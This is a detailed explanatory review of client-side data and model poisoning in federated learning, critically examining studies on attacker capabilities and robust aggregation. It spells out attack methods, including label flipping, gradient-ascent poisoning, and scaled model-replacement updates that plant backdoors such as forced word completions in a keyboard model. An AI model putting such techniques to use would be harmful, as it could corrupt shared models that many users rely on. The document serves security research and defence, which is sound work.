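# Data poisoning and model poisoning by clients in federated learning: what attackers can control and how much it matters

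## Where an attacker can interfere with a client's training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many devices or organisations that hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but private. Later users include Apple, for speech recognition, and groups of hospitals and banks that want a joint model without pooling their records.

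The server never sees the clients' data, so it has little evidence for telling honest clients from dishonest ones. An attacker who controls a client can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data, and the unaltered software computes the update from it. In model poisoning, the attacker sends the server an update of their choice, whether or not any training produced it. Some papers call model poisoning a "gradient attack" or a "Byzantine attack"; in distributed computing, a Byzantine component is one that may send any output. Researchers agree that both kinds of poisoning are possible, but disagree about how much more an attacker gains by choosing the update instead of changing the data, and about how many attackers are able to do so.

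### One round on a phone keyboard

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word can learn from typed text without human labelling, because the word the user typed next is the right answer. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has learned from its users this way for years, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a round of this training.

The server picks n phones out of the N that are in the programme, usually hundreds to thousands, and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long vector of numbers called parameters. Each phone splits its stored phrases into small batches. For every batch it works out which small change to the parameters would most reduce the model's errors on those phrases, and takes a step in that direction; the learning rate sets the length of the step. This is stochastic gradient descent. After a few passes over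 its data the phone holds a slightly different model. Write w for the global model it received and w_k for the model that phone k ended with. The update is the difference between them:

u_k = w_k − w

The server averages the updates, adds the average to w, and starts the next round from the result. The original algorithm of McMahan and colleagues weights each client's update by its share of the data, which for client k is its number of examples, s_k, divided by the total number of examples among the clients in that round.

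*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes in more detail the software on the phone that an attacker would tamper with. The keyboard app stores training examples in a small database, the "example store". When the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, separate software asks the server for work. It receives the global model and a "plan" that specifies the computation, fetches the examples, runs the plan and reports back.

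Google has since put a different system into production for Gboard. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and secure hardware on the server side computes the gradients (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Because phones no longer send updates, an attacker who controls one seems able to do little more than upload false data. Nearly all research on poisoning still assumes the older design.

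### What the attacker can change

The earliest point at which an attacker can interfere is the example store, the phone's database of training data. An attacker who wants the keyboard to suggest a particular bank after "my money is with" can type that phrase and the bank's name a few thousand times, or have malware write the examples into the database. The rest of the software then works as Google intended. The attack doesn't require a hacked phone. Bonawitz and colleagues mention content farms that steer a model with genuine, uncompromised phones, but they set the problem aside. In image classification, the standard method is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the labels and leaves the images unchanged.

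*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists training settings that a malicious participant may control, including the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the batch size, along with the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. More passes or a higher learning rate will usually produce a larger update from the same phrases. The order of the examples is also a setting, and changing it can do more harm than it might seem.

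An attacker can also lie about the size of its dataset. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that clients report this number themselves and that the server, for privacy reasons, has no good way to check it. They call a false report a weight attack. If 99 honest phones hold 200 phrases each and the hundredth claims 19,800, it carries half the weight of the round. This attack may be hard to separate from outright model poisoning, though. In Bonawitz and colleagues' pseudocode, the phone multiplies its update by its weight and returns both, so an attacker who can falsify the weight can probably alter the update too.

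Last is the update itself. The attacker ignores the phrases and replaces the vector that the phone is about to send. With a plain average and equal weights this is a startling amount of power. If the attacker wants the average of the n updates to equal some vector t, and knows the other updates, the right thing to send is

u = n·t − (sum of the other updates)

and the average comes out as t exactly. Shi and colleagues describe the special case where the attacker cancels everyone else's contribution. In practice nobody on a phone knows what the other phones are sending, but a long enough vector will swamp them anyway.

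### Two attackers and the ground between them

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) defines attackers by what they can change. An honest client computes Φ(w, H; D), where Φ is the prescribed training procedure, w is the global model, H is the settings the server sent, and D is the client's data. A data poisoner changes only the data, replacing D with another dataset D′, so the server receives Φ(w, H; D′). A model poisoner can send the server any vector in place of the computed result.

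Papers from 2026 still distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning by whether the attacker can interfere with local training. *PCDM* (2026), which proposes a method for generating poisoned data, assumes malicious clients that cannot interfere with the local training process. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) calls model poisoning the stronger attack because the updates need not correspond to ordinary local training.

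No experiment is needed to show that a model poisoner is at least as powerful as a data poisoner who controls the same clients. Whatever update a data poisoner gets by feeding D′ to the honest software, a model poisoner on the same phone can get by doing the same and sending the result unchanged. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. A defence that stops every possible model poisoning attack would therefore also stop every data poisoning attack, but a defence that stops every data poisoning attack might not stop every model poisoning attack.

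The argument does not establish how much stronger model poisoning is. An update is reachable if honest training can produce it from data the system accepts. Controlling the update directly adds a great deal if the set of reachable updates is small and harmless, but little if that set contains vectors nearly as damaging as the worst ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey, conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger, but adds that no formal result was known to its writers. It suggests that the answer depends on how many parameters the model has relative to the data. It also notes that an attacker may be able to poison data on many more clients than they can fully take over. This complicates the comparison, because the claim that model poisoning is never weaker holds for one client against one client, not for a thousand clients with poisoned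 data against ten that the attacker fully controls. *XFED* (2026) states that data poisoning has proved only minimally effective at lowering a global model's accuracy, which is probably the majority opinion among people who design attacks.

In the notation above, an attacker who can change the settings sends Φ(w, H′; D), or Φ(w, H′; D′) if they can also change the data. A model poisoner can send either update. An attacker who controls both data and settings is at least as strong as a data poisoner, but one who controls only the settings can't be ranked against a data poisoner in general, because each can produce updates that the other cannot. Changing the data can sometimes have a similar effect to changing the settings. For example, storing every phrase ten times has much the same effect as running ten passes instead of one, and it also raises the client's weight without the client misreporting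 how many examples it has.

The best evidence of how much an attacker could achieve through settings alone comes from outside federated learning. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) trained models centrally and let an attacker change only the order of genuine training examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a normally trained network reached 90.5% accuracy on test images. When the attacker shuffled whole batches, accuracy reached 78–80%. When the attacker sorted individual images by how badly a stand-in model handled them, accuracy peaked at 26–31% during the first pass through the data, before the attacker had begun reordering. The team also planted hidden behaviours by picking genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of doctored ones. These behaviours worked 91% of the time if the attacker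 could read the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for doctored images.

The attack works because gradient descent processes examples in sequence. Over one pass with learning rate η, the order of the batches affects the result only through terms in η² and higher, because the main term, proportional to η, is a sum that is the same in any order. A phone takes only a few small steps on a few hundred phrases before the server averages its work with everyone else's, so the higher-order terms can build up much less than they do over 100 passes through CIFAR-10. Reordering examples can still affect training on a phone, but the results from centralised training are not a good estimate of the size of the effect.

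### Knowledge and timing

Write access is one dimension of an attack. Two others tend to correlate with it, and treating all three as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Knowledge is what the attacker can read. A white-box attacker can read the parameters of the current global model, while a no-box attacker sees neither the parameters nor the outputs. The 2019 survey adds an intermediate case, in which the attacker holds an out-of-date copy of the model from the last round in which one of their clients took part. Timing is when the attacker chooses what to do. The attacker fixes an offline attack before training starts, but recomputes an online attack as training proceeds. In the keyboard example, someone who types the bank's name all through January and then forgets about it is running a no-box, offline attack.

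The two kinds of write access, two kinds of knowledge and two kinds of timing give eight combinations. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that only two of them matter in deployed systems: no-box, offline data poisoning and white-box, online model poisoning. They reason that the model a phone uses for its suggestions is different from the model in training, so an attacker has to break into the phone to read the model in training, and once inside may as well rewrite the update.

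That may accurately describe real attackers, but an experiment comparing those two attackers changes three things at once, so it can't show that write access alone causes the difference in damage. The combinations they exclude are at least coherent. Pillutla and colleagues define "adaptive data poisoning", in which the attacker reads the global model each round and picks new data to suit it, while the training code runs as intended. This attacker needs only read access to the model and write access to the data.

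Timing also depends on how often a client can take part in training. Daly and colleagues report that in Gboard's older system, a single phone could join at most eight of the 5,000 rounds used to train an English model, with at least 561 rounds between turns. An online attacker with one phone would therefore have few chances to adapt its attack during training, but controlling thousands of phones would give it many more.

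### Goals and settings

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. On the keyboard, everybody would get worse suggestions. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such attacks deserve attention even when accuracy drops by only a few percentage points, because a company whose model scores 80% cannot know that it would have scored 85% without the attack.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model keeps its normal accuracy on others. One example is a model that completes "my money is with" with a bank's name chosen by the attacker. The 2019 survey gives another, an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. According to the survey, backdoors and untargeted attacks lie on a continuum, since a backdoor triggered by a feature present in every input amounts to an untargeted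 attack.

The kind of federation matters as much as the attacker's goal. Cross-device systems train on thousands to billions of consumer devices and use a small fraction of them each round. Cross-silo systems connect a few organisations, up to about a hundred, and normally all of them take part in every round. A malicious hospital in a group of ten therefore supplies a tenth of the updates each round, while a single malicious phone among a billion may have no significant effect.

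### How the server combines updates

Everything so far has assumed a plain average, which lets a single client shift the result by any amount. For example, if four honest phones propose changing a parameter by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and an attacker's phone proposes 50, the average is about 10, which would wreck the model. Other aggregation rules try to limit how far one client can shift the result.

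The median and the trimmed mean both treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, which here is 0.02. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest values, where m is the number of attackers the server expects, and averages the rest. With m = 1, that gives about 0.023.

In norm bounding, the server measures the length of each client's whole update. If the length exceeds a fixed limit τ, the server multiplies the update by τ divided by its length, which shrinks it to the limit and keeps its direction. The server then takes an ordinary average. With a limit of 0.05, the attacker's 50 becomes 0.05 and the average is 0.026, so the attacker still has a small influence on the result.

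Multi-Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. It repeatedly selects the update closest to its neighbours until it has selected a fixed number of updates, then averages them. Like the trimmed mean, it needs a figure for the number of attackers.

These rules reduce accuracy only slightly when nobody is attacking. In a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, the plain average, trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. An extreme value such as 50 is easy to filter out, but a careful model poisoner keeps every number in an update, and the update's distance from other clients' updates, within the range that honest clients produce, while still pushing the model in a harmful direction. Privacy technology can also make these rules harder to apply. Google trained some Gboard models with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol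 that reveals the average of the updates but hides each individual one, so the server cannot simply sort them or throw some out.

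## The view that realistic attackers can only poison data

Papers on poisoning attacks have often assumed that the attacker controls up to a quarter of all clients, and papers on defences have assumed up to half. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers have been testing unrealistic attackers. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well, but Google also has an interest in the conclusion.

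They accept that some attackers can choose the update a phone sends, but argue that these attackers will control very few phones. Attackers who can only change data will control more phones but do little harm with each. In *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, a talk on the same work, Houmansadr calls the clients that send chosen updates "sophisticated but few" and those with poisoned data "naïve but many". The argument covers only untargeted attacks, and the same authors concede that simple label flipping can succeed as a backdoor attack even when the server uses strong defences.

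### From eight kinds of attacker to two

Shejwalkar and colleagues first rule out no-box model poisoning, both online and offline, from the eight combinations of access, knowledge and timing. Anyone who can rewrite an update has broken into the software that holds the global model, and so can also read the model.

They next consider attackers who can read the model but either change only the data or fix their attack in advance. The server sends the current model only to the few phones it picks for a round, so to see it regularly, an attacker must control enough phones that the server picks at least one of them in most rounds. They argue that an attacker with that much control would use the stronger attack and rewrite updates as training proceeds. This rules out white-box offline model poisoning and both online and offline white-box data poisoning. They also rule out no-box online data poisoning,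 because an attacker who sees nothing of the model has nothing to adapt to. This leaves no-box offline data poisoning and white-box online model poisoning.

The step about white-box access describes what an attacker would prefer, and it fits poorly with the paper's later assumption that a model poisoner controls 0.01% of clients. If the server picks 50 clients a round, such an attacker controls a selected client in about one round in 200, far from "most rounds". The white-box online attacker who remains after the elimination therefore sees the current model only occasionally.

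### What it costs to control the update

The argument for a figure as low as 0.01% is economic. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and root them, removing the restrictions that stop an owner from altering the system software. They could pay for access to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, if it is large, undetected and gives administrative control. Or they could build a new botnet by compromising a popular app, or a software kit that many apps include, and exploiting unpatched security holes in the phones.

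Running the botnet costs more. The botnet has to evade antimalware scans and, if the app's developer uses them, services such as Google's SafetyNet, which check a phone for signs of tampering. The attacker may need a skilled engineering team to keep the malicious training code compatible with each version of the app and to reverse-engineer training tasks that change often.

That team could put its access to better use. It could make the app misbehave directly, which would look to the user much like a bad model, or it could steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or demand ransoms. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an insider at the app's developer could more plausibly control a double-digit share of clients, but that person could probably control the server too, and would not need to poison anything from the client side.

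They therefore cap the share of compromised clients at about 0.1% for data poisoning, which requires no break-in, and about 0.01% for model poisoning. They took these figures from surveys of the field and discussion among specialists, and did not measure how many phones any attacker has controlled. Both ceilings and the tenfold ratio between them are informed guesses at an order of magnitude.

The cost argument also limits the number of phones an attacker can buy, whereas the ceilings are percentages of all clients. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, not counting software development. That is a real obstacle. But the paper's range for realistic cross-device systems starts at 1,000 clients, where a single rooted $25 phone is 0.1% of the federation, ten times the ceiling. Ten phones, for $250, would make up about 1%. The argument is therefore persuasive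 for a keyboard used by a billion people but weak for a small app. It also assumes that the attacker wants money. A rival company or a government that wanted to make the model worse might not care that bank fraud is more profitable.

Attackers might also do without phones by creating fake clients. Shejwalkar's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), which reworks the paper, assumes that production systems already stop Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many clients. The thesis argues that a provider that let in millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates what fake clients would cost. In one set of its experiments on handwriting recognition, with 3,400 genuine clients, 179 fake ones cost $179, made up 5% of the total and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.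 Spending $1,458 raised the share to 30% and the loss to 14.4 points. If a fake client does cost a dollar, the ceilings depend on how well the provider screens its clients, which depends on the security of real devices, and that needs separate evidence.

### Flipping labels in the right quantity

To give both attackers a fair trial, Shejwalkar and colleagues designed new attacks for each. The two share an aim, which is to move the server's combined update as far as possible from where honest clients alone would have put it. If f is the server's aggregation rule and u′ is the malicious update, the attacker looks for the u′ that maximises

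‖ average(honest updates) − f(honest updates, copies of u′) ‖

The attacker cannot see other people's updates, so they estimate those updates by training normally on the compromised phones' genuine data. A data poisoner must also find a dataset D′ that produces the update u′ when trained on honestly.

The data poisoner starts by pooling the genuine examples from all the compromised phones and giving them wrong labels. In the static version, with C classes numbered from 0, label y becomes C − 1 − y. With 62 classes, for example, 0 becomes 61 and 1 becomes 60. In the dynamic version, the attacker trains a stand-in model on the pooled data and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. If the attacker needs more examples, they create them by adding random noise to the ones they have, and flip those labels as well.

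More mislabelled data means more training steps in the wrong direction, which produces a longer update that makes the model worse on genuine examples. The attacker therefore uses a lot of it against a plain average, norm bounding or the trimmed mean. Against Multi-Krum the attacker has to use less, because Multi-Krum rejects updates that lie far from the others. In the handwriting experiments, an honest client held about 24 examples on average. Multi-Krum discarded most poisoned updates that came from even slightly more data than that, and accepted most of them only when the poisoned set had about 10 examples. The experiments tested poisoned sets from half to three times the size of the honest average, with ten runs for each size, and the paper reports the most damaging result.

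A real no-box attacker could not pick the best size this way, because they would never see the results. The dynamic version also benefits from the attacker knowing the global model's architecture, and it did less damage when the stand-in had a different one. Both choices favour the attacker, so a finding of little harm is more convincing.

Label flipping is still a crude way to choose D′. A more refined method optimises each poisoned example by tracing its effect back through training. Shejwalkar and colleagues rejected this method because an earlier team had needed ten days to make 240 examples against a very simple model, and those examples did no more damage than flipped labels. This is evidence about only one slow method, and better ones may exist.

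Their theoretical reason for expecting data poisoning to be weak is that honest training cannot produce every vector. The preprint's example is that valid data always give a gradient of zero for a parameter whose value is zero. This is not true in general. If a model predicts w·x and its error is (w·x − y)², the gradient at w = 0 is −2xy, which is zero only when x or y is zero. Shejwalkar's thesis instead uses the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is 0 or 1. Some updates are surely out of a data poisoner's reach, but neither example shows whether the reachable ones are harmless.

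### Running training backwards

The model poisoner uses projected gradient ascent. The attacker takes the global model the phone has just received and trains it to increase its error on genuine data. The attacker then subtracts the original model from the result to get a harmful update.

A long harmful update would be easy to spot, so the attacker shrinks it to the average length τ of the honest updates they can compute. They multiply it by a factor γ, simulate the server's aggregation rule, measure how far the combined update moves, and repeat with larger values of γ. The attacker keeps the γ that moves the combined update furthest, because the attack does nothing if γ is too small and the rule discards the update if γ is too large.

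The search is simpler for some rules. A plain average includes every update, so the attacker multiplies by a huge factor, such as 10²⁰. Under norm bounding, the authors assume that the attacker knows the limit and sends an update of exactly that length. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker uses the largest γ at which the rule still accepts all the malicious updates. The authors also ran three older model poisoning attacks. One of them, "Little Is Enough", adds a small multiple of the standard deviation to every parameter of the average honest update.

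### Results with a plain average

Companies keep their training data private, so the experiments used three public datasets. FEMNIST contains 671,585 images of handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people, and the team split each person's images into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes, among 5,000. In each round, the server picked 50 clients for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two datasets. Training ran for 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 500 rounds on each of the others.

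The plain average matters most here, because according to Shejwalkar and colleagues it was the only rule that deployed systems used at the time. Their introduction gives these accuracies, in per cent, with each attacker at its ceiling:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
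| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper concludes that even an undefended system is "highly robust". That seems a fair description of these numbers for data poisoning, but it overstates the robustness to model poisoning. By the authors' own standard, an untargeted attack matters if it lowers accuracy by a few points, and here a handful of clients out of 34,000 lowered it by ten.

The FEMNIST figures are also in doubt. In the introduction, Shejwalkar and colleagues give accuracy losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning. In the results section, they give about 5 and about 2 for the same two shares of compromised clients, which reverses the ranking of the attackers. Both pairs remain in the version for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and Shejwalkar repeats the results-section pair in the thesis. The reported accuracy without an attack also varies,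 from 82.3% to 83.4% on FEMNIST and from 81.2% to 85.4% on Purchase. Another passage calls data poisoning on FEMNIST negligible with up to 1% of clients compromised and 20,000 poisoned examples on each, although the 5-point loss came from the same number of examples with 10% of clients compromised. The paper's FEMNIST results therefore support a loss between 0 and 5 points for data poisoning and between 2 and 10 for model poisoning, which is not enough to determine which attacker did more harm.

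### How often the attacker gets a turn

The paper attributes the small losses to the way the server picks clients. When only 50 out of 34,000 take part in each round, most rounds contain no attacker. This explanation is sound, but it also means that the two attackers in the headline comparison have very unequal chances to take part. Over 500 rounds of 50 clients, the server fills 25,000 places. A data poisoner with 0.1% of clients can expect 25 of them, and a model poisoner with 0.01% can expect 2.5. On Purchase the figures are 12.5 and 1.25, and the model poisoner has about a 29% chance of never taking part.

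CIFAR-10 is split among 1,000 clients, so a malicious share of 0.01% is a tenth of a client. On Purchase it is half a client. The paper does not explain how the team simulated these fractions. They might have given each selected client a 0.01% chance of being malicious, which would imitate a much larger population, or put one malicious client into some runs and none into others. Either would be reasonable, but the two can give different results, and a reader who wants to repeat the experiment has to guess the method.

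The losses look even smaller because Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. Yet they write that under a plain average, the global model learns nothing more once the server selects a single model poisoner. If so, the model must reach its peak accuracy before that client is first selected. On FEMNIST, a model poisoner at the ceiling waits an average of 200 rounds to be selected, and by then the model has probably learned most of what it will learn. An accuracy of 73.4% may therefore describe a model that trained normally for a while and then collapsed.

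The peak has some practical use because a company that keeps old copies of its model could notice the collapse and go back to the best one. An update multiplied by 10²⁰ would also be easy to notice. But the peak does not measure how well the model performs at the end of training, and it also understates the harm from data poisoning. A data poisoner with 25 turns in 500 rounds leaves long clean stretches in which honest clients can repair the damage and the model can reach a new peak.

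Another chapter of Shejwalkar's thesis reports very different results for accuracy at the end of training. With 10% of clients sending malicious updates, a plain average ended at 10.0% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing among ten classes, and at 6.3% on FEMNIST. That share of clients is a thousand times the ceiling for model poisoning, so the result does not refute the argument about realistic attackers. It does show that plain averaging held up under realistic conditions because attackers rarely took part. The paper presents its findings as contradicting earlier claims that a single malicious client can ruin a plain average. The findings and the claims are compatible, because one such client can ruin the model in any round it joins but seldom joins one in a large federation. The thesis still says that "even a single malicious client" can jeopardise plain averaging.

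### The two attackers at equal shares

A fair test of write access would give the data poisoning and model poisoning attackers the same number of clients. The paper's closest test compromises 1% of clients and limits the poisoned data to 100 times what an honest client holds. With CIFAR-10 clients holding 50 images each and FEMNIST clients holding 200, the plain average withstood every data poisoning attack, while the damage from model poisoning "remains high".

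The runs that varied the number of clients per round are consistent with this. Again with 1% of clients malicious, picking more clients each round made model poisoning more damaging to a plain average but had no noticeable effect on data poisoning. A model poisoner needs to be picked only once, and that happens sooner when each round includes more clients. Label flippers need to make up a sizeable share of a round, and their share stays at about 1% however many clients the server picks.

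So under plain averaging, a client that controls its update does far more damage than one using these particular data attacks. The argument for worrying little about model poisoning therefore rests almost entirely on the 0.01% ceiling. Even with equal shares of clients, though, the two attackers differ in knowledge and timing.

### Results with robust rules

Once the server uses norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, data poisoning and model poisoning do nearly the same damage. When each attacker controlled its ceiling share of clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any dataset. With 1% of clients compromised, the loss stayed below 1 point in most settings. To test whether damage would build up over time, the team ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients, ten times the ceiling. Accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and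 the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding.

This is the best evidence in the paper, since it would hold even if the ceilings were far off. It also supports the paper's practical advice to use norm bounding. Multi-Krum compares every update with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, and a round can have as many as 5,000 clients. Norm bounding only measures each update's length. The experiments also gave Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean the true number of attackers, which no real server has.

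These defenses fail when enough clients are malicious. In the end-of-training results in Shejwalkar's thesis, 10% malicious clients reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.9% to 56.3% under the trimmed mean and from 84.7% to 58.8% under Multi-Krum. With 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell below 26% under both rules, although in theory they should withstand up to 25%. Stronger attacks may also succeed with fewer malicious clients. Xie, Fang and Gong observe in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier attacks coordinate malicious clients within a round but not across rounds, so their effects partly cancel out. Results from the 2021 attacks may therefore understate the damage a model poisoner can do by coordinating across rounds, and later benchmarks are a better guide to how each rule performs.

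### A cap on each client's data

Data poisoning against a plain average gets stronger as the attacker adds mislabelled examples. The main experiments used extreme amounts, with 20,000 per malicious client on FEMNIST and Purchase and 50,000 on CIFAR-10, which is as many images as CIFAR-10's whole training set. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average honest client's data a realistic maximum, or about 2,000 examples on FEMNIST, because a phone has little time and processing power for each round.

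They then varied the amount of poisoned data from 1 to 10,000 times the honest average on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. The damage rose only slightly as the amount increased, and they judged it negligible even at 1,000 times the average when up to 1% of clients were compromised. They conclude that limiting how much data each client may contribute is a simple and effective defence, and that a server facing only data poisoners does not need elaborate aggregation rules. Houmansadr's slides report no effect under such a limit even with 10% of clients compromised.

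The server cannot see how much data a phone holds, but the training software can enforce the limit by reading only the first few hundred examples. A data poisoner leaves that software alone, so the limit is a very good defence if realistic attackers can only poison data. It gives no protection against a model poisoner, who controls the code and can ignore the limit.

How tight the cap should be depends on whether the server weights clients by their number of examples. The paper describes an unweighted average, in which a phone with 20,000 poisoned examples counts the same as a phone with 20 honest ones. Under McMahan and colleagues' original weighting, in a round with 49 honest phones holding 20 examples each, a poisoned phone with 20,000 would have 95% of the weight, and even at the supposedly realistic 2,000 it would have 67%. A system that weights clients this way would need a much lower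 cap than 100 times the average, or a separate limit on the weights. The experiments do not cover weighted averaging, which is probably where data poisoning would be most effective.

### Hospitals and banks

In cross-silo systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out model poisoning without testing it. They argue that an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there undetected through many rounds, whereas ordinary data breaches are brief and involve only stealing information. Otherwise, the institutions would have to collude, in breach of contract, or one of them would have to hack another and risk prosecution. They grant that a strong enough financial incentive could bring this about, but they think it unlikely.

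That leaves the institutions' customers and patients, who can supply false data. The team simulated 50 institutions, let each malicious user contribute 100 times the average user's data, and assumed that nobody checked the labels. They found no effect, even with a plain average, whether the malicious users were concentrated in a few institutions or spread evenly.

If all the malicious users belong to one bank, that bank's update is worthless, but the other 49 banks outweigh it. It is harder to explain why malicious users spread evenly across the banks also have no effect. In the paper's illustration, each bank has up to 50 users, one of whom is malicious. That user would supply 100 units of data against 49 from everyone else, so about two thirds of the examples in every bank would carry false labels. The paper attributes the lack of effect to the large number of honest users in each bank,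 but this does not account for how much data the malicious user supplies. Either the simulated attackers contributed less than the description implies, or the models were remarkably tolerant of bad labels.

Excluding model poisoning leaves the larger gap. In the phone setting, attacks did little damage mostly because the server picked a few clients out of thousands, so it rarely included an attacker's update. Hospitals and banks take part in every round, so if an employee at one of them did alter the training software, a server using a plain average would include the malicious update every time.

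## The view that whoever controls the device controls the update

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied distributed training on computing clusters where some machines misbehave. Each machine, or worker, computes a gradient from a sample of the data, and a server combines the gradients into one step. The paper lets a faulty worker send any vector instead of listing specific faults, such as stalling or holding a skewed sample. It proves that one such worker can dictate the result if the server uses an average or any other weighted sum.

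The proof takes a few lines. Let V₁ to Vₙ be the vectors the server receives and λ₁ to λₙ its weights, none of them zero. The server computes

F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ

Suppose worker n wants the result to be some vector U. Write S for everything the other workers contribute, λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁. Worker n sends

Vₙ = (U − S) / λₙ

and the server gets F = S + (U − S) = U.

With equal weights, this is the cancelling update described earlier for a plain average. Reweighting does not help in the general case either. If the server gives a client it suspects a hundredth of the usual weight, the client can send a vector a hundred times as long. Only a weight of zero stops the attack, and the server has to know which client to exclude.

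The proof assumes that the worker knows S, the weighted sum of the other workers' updates, which a worker on a phone does not. But a worker who ignores S and sends U/λₙ still gets close to the target U, because the server computes U + S, and S is only one round of ordinary training.

The paper therefore replaced averaging with Krum, the rule on which Multi-Krum is based. Krum selects the vector with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of faulty ones. A simpler rule would pick the vector closest to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. One sends an extreme vector that shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other sends that shifted centre, which the rule then selects.

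Blanchard and colleagues proved that if f of n workers are faulty and n is greater than 2f + 2, Krum's choice points on average roughly along the true gradient, whatever the faulty workers send and however much they know. The proof assumes that honest workers draw independent samples from the same data and that their gradients lie close to the true one. For 100 workers with 20 faulty, the paper's formula requires the typical error of an honest gradient to be less than about 1/36 of the true gradient's length. A gradient computed from a few hundred of one person's phrases on a phone will not come near that accuracy. The condition also gets harder to meet as training converges, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the differences between people's phrases remain.

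### Why assume that a client can send anything

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) argues that whoever controls a phone controls the update it sends. The server designs the training procedure but cannot see the data or the computation, and existing frameworks did not check that a client had trained correctly. The server receives only a few million numbers from each phone. Secure aggregation hides even those, so the server can neither spot an odd update nor trace it to a phone.

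A phone is controlled by its owner, or by malware the owner has installed. Some crowd-sourced training projects accept anyone who runs the software, modified or not. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that no provider with millions of participants can be sure that all of them are honest. They contrast traditional data poisoning, where the attacker is assumed to control a sizeable part of the training data, with federated learning, where the attacker may have only one client but controls everything that happens on it.

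Assuming arbitrary updates is also useful even if few attackers can send them, because a guarantee against a model poisoner covers a data poisoner on the same client. Krum's guarantee puts no condition on the f faulty vectors, so where its premises hold, it covers flipped labels, altered learning rates, broken memory chips and attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Testing a defence against known attacks does not provide that guarantee.

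The guarantee covers at most f clients, though. A server that plans for 20 arbitrary updates per round has no guarantee against 60 clients with mislabelled photographs. If data poisoners can reach many more clients than model poisoners can, the server's worst case may be a large number of poisoned clients that each have less control over their updates.

The argument also depends on the client computing the update, so it does not carry over to Gboard's newer system.

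### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned the weakness of averaging into a practical attack. Their attacker wants to plant a backdoor, such as making a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker starts from the current global model w and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples until the resulting model, x, performs well on both. The attacker wants the server to adopt x as its next global model.

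With n equally weighted clients in the round, the attacker sends

u = n(x − w) − (sum of the other updates) ≈ n(x − w)

The approximation drops the honest updates, which largely cancel out once the model is close to convergence. If they don't cancel, the server ends up with x plus one ordinary step, which is usually good enough. The paper's formula uses N/η instead of n, where N is the total number of clients and η is a learning rate the server applies to the combined update. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise its guess a little each time and check whether the backdoor works.

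In a round with 50 equally weighted clients, each update moves the average by a fiftieth of its length. Suppose a parameter is 0.30 in the global model and 0.34 in the attacker's model. An unscaled update of 0.04 moves the parameter by only 0.0008. If the attacker multiplies the update by 50, to 2.0, the average moves by 0.04 and the parameter lands on 0.34, plus or minus whatever the other 49 clients contribute. The same happens to every other parameter at once, so a single client can replace the global model with its own.

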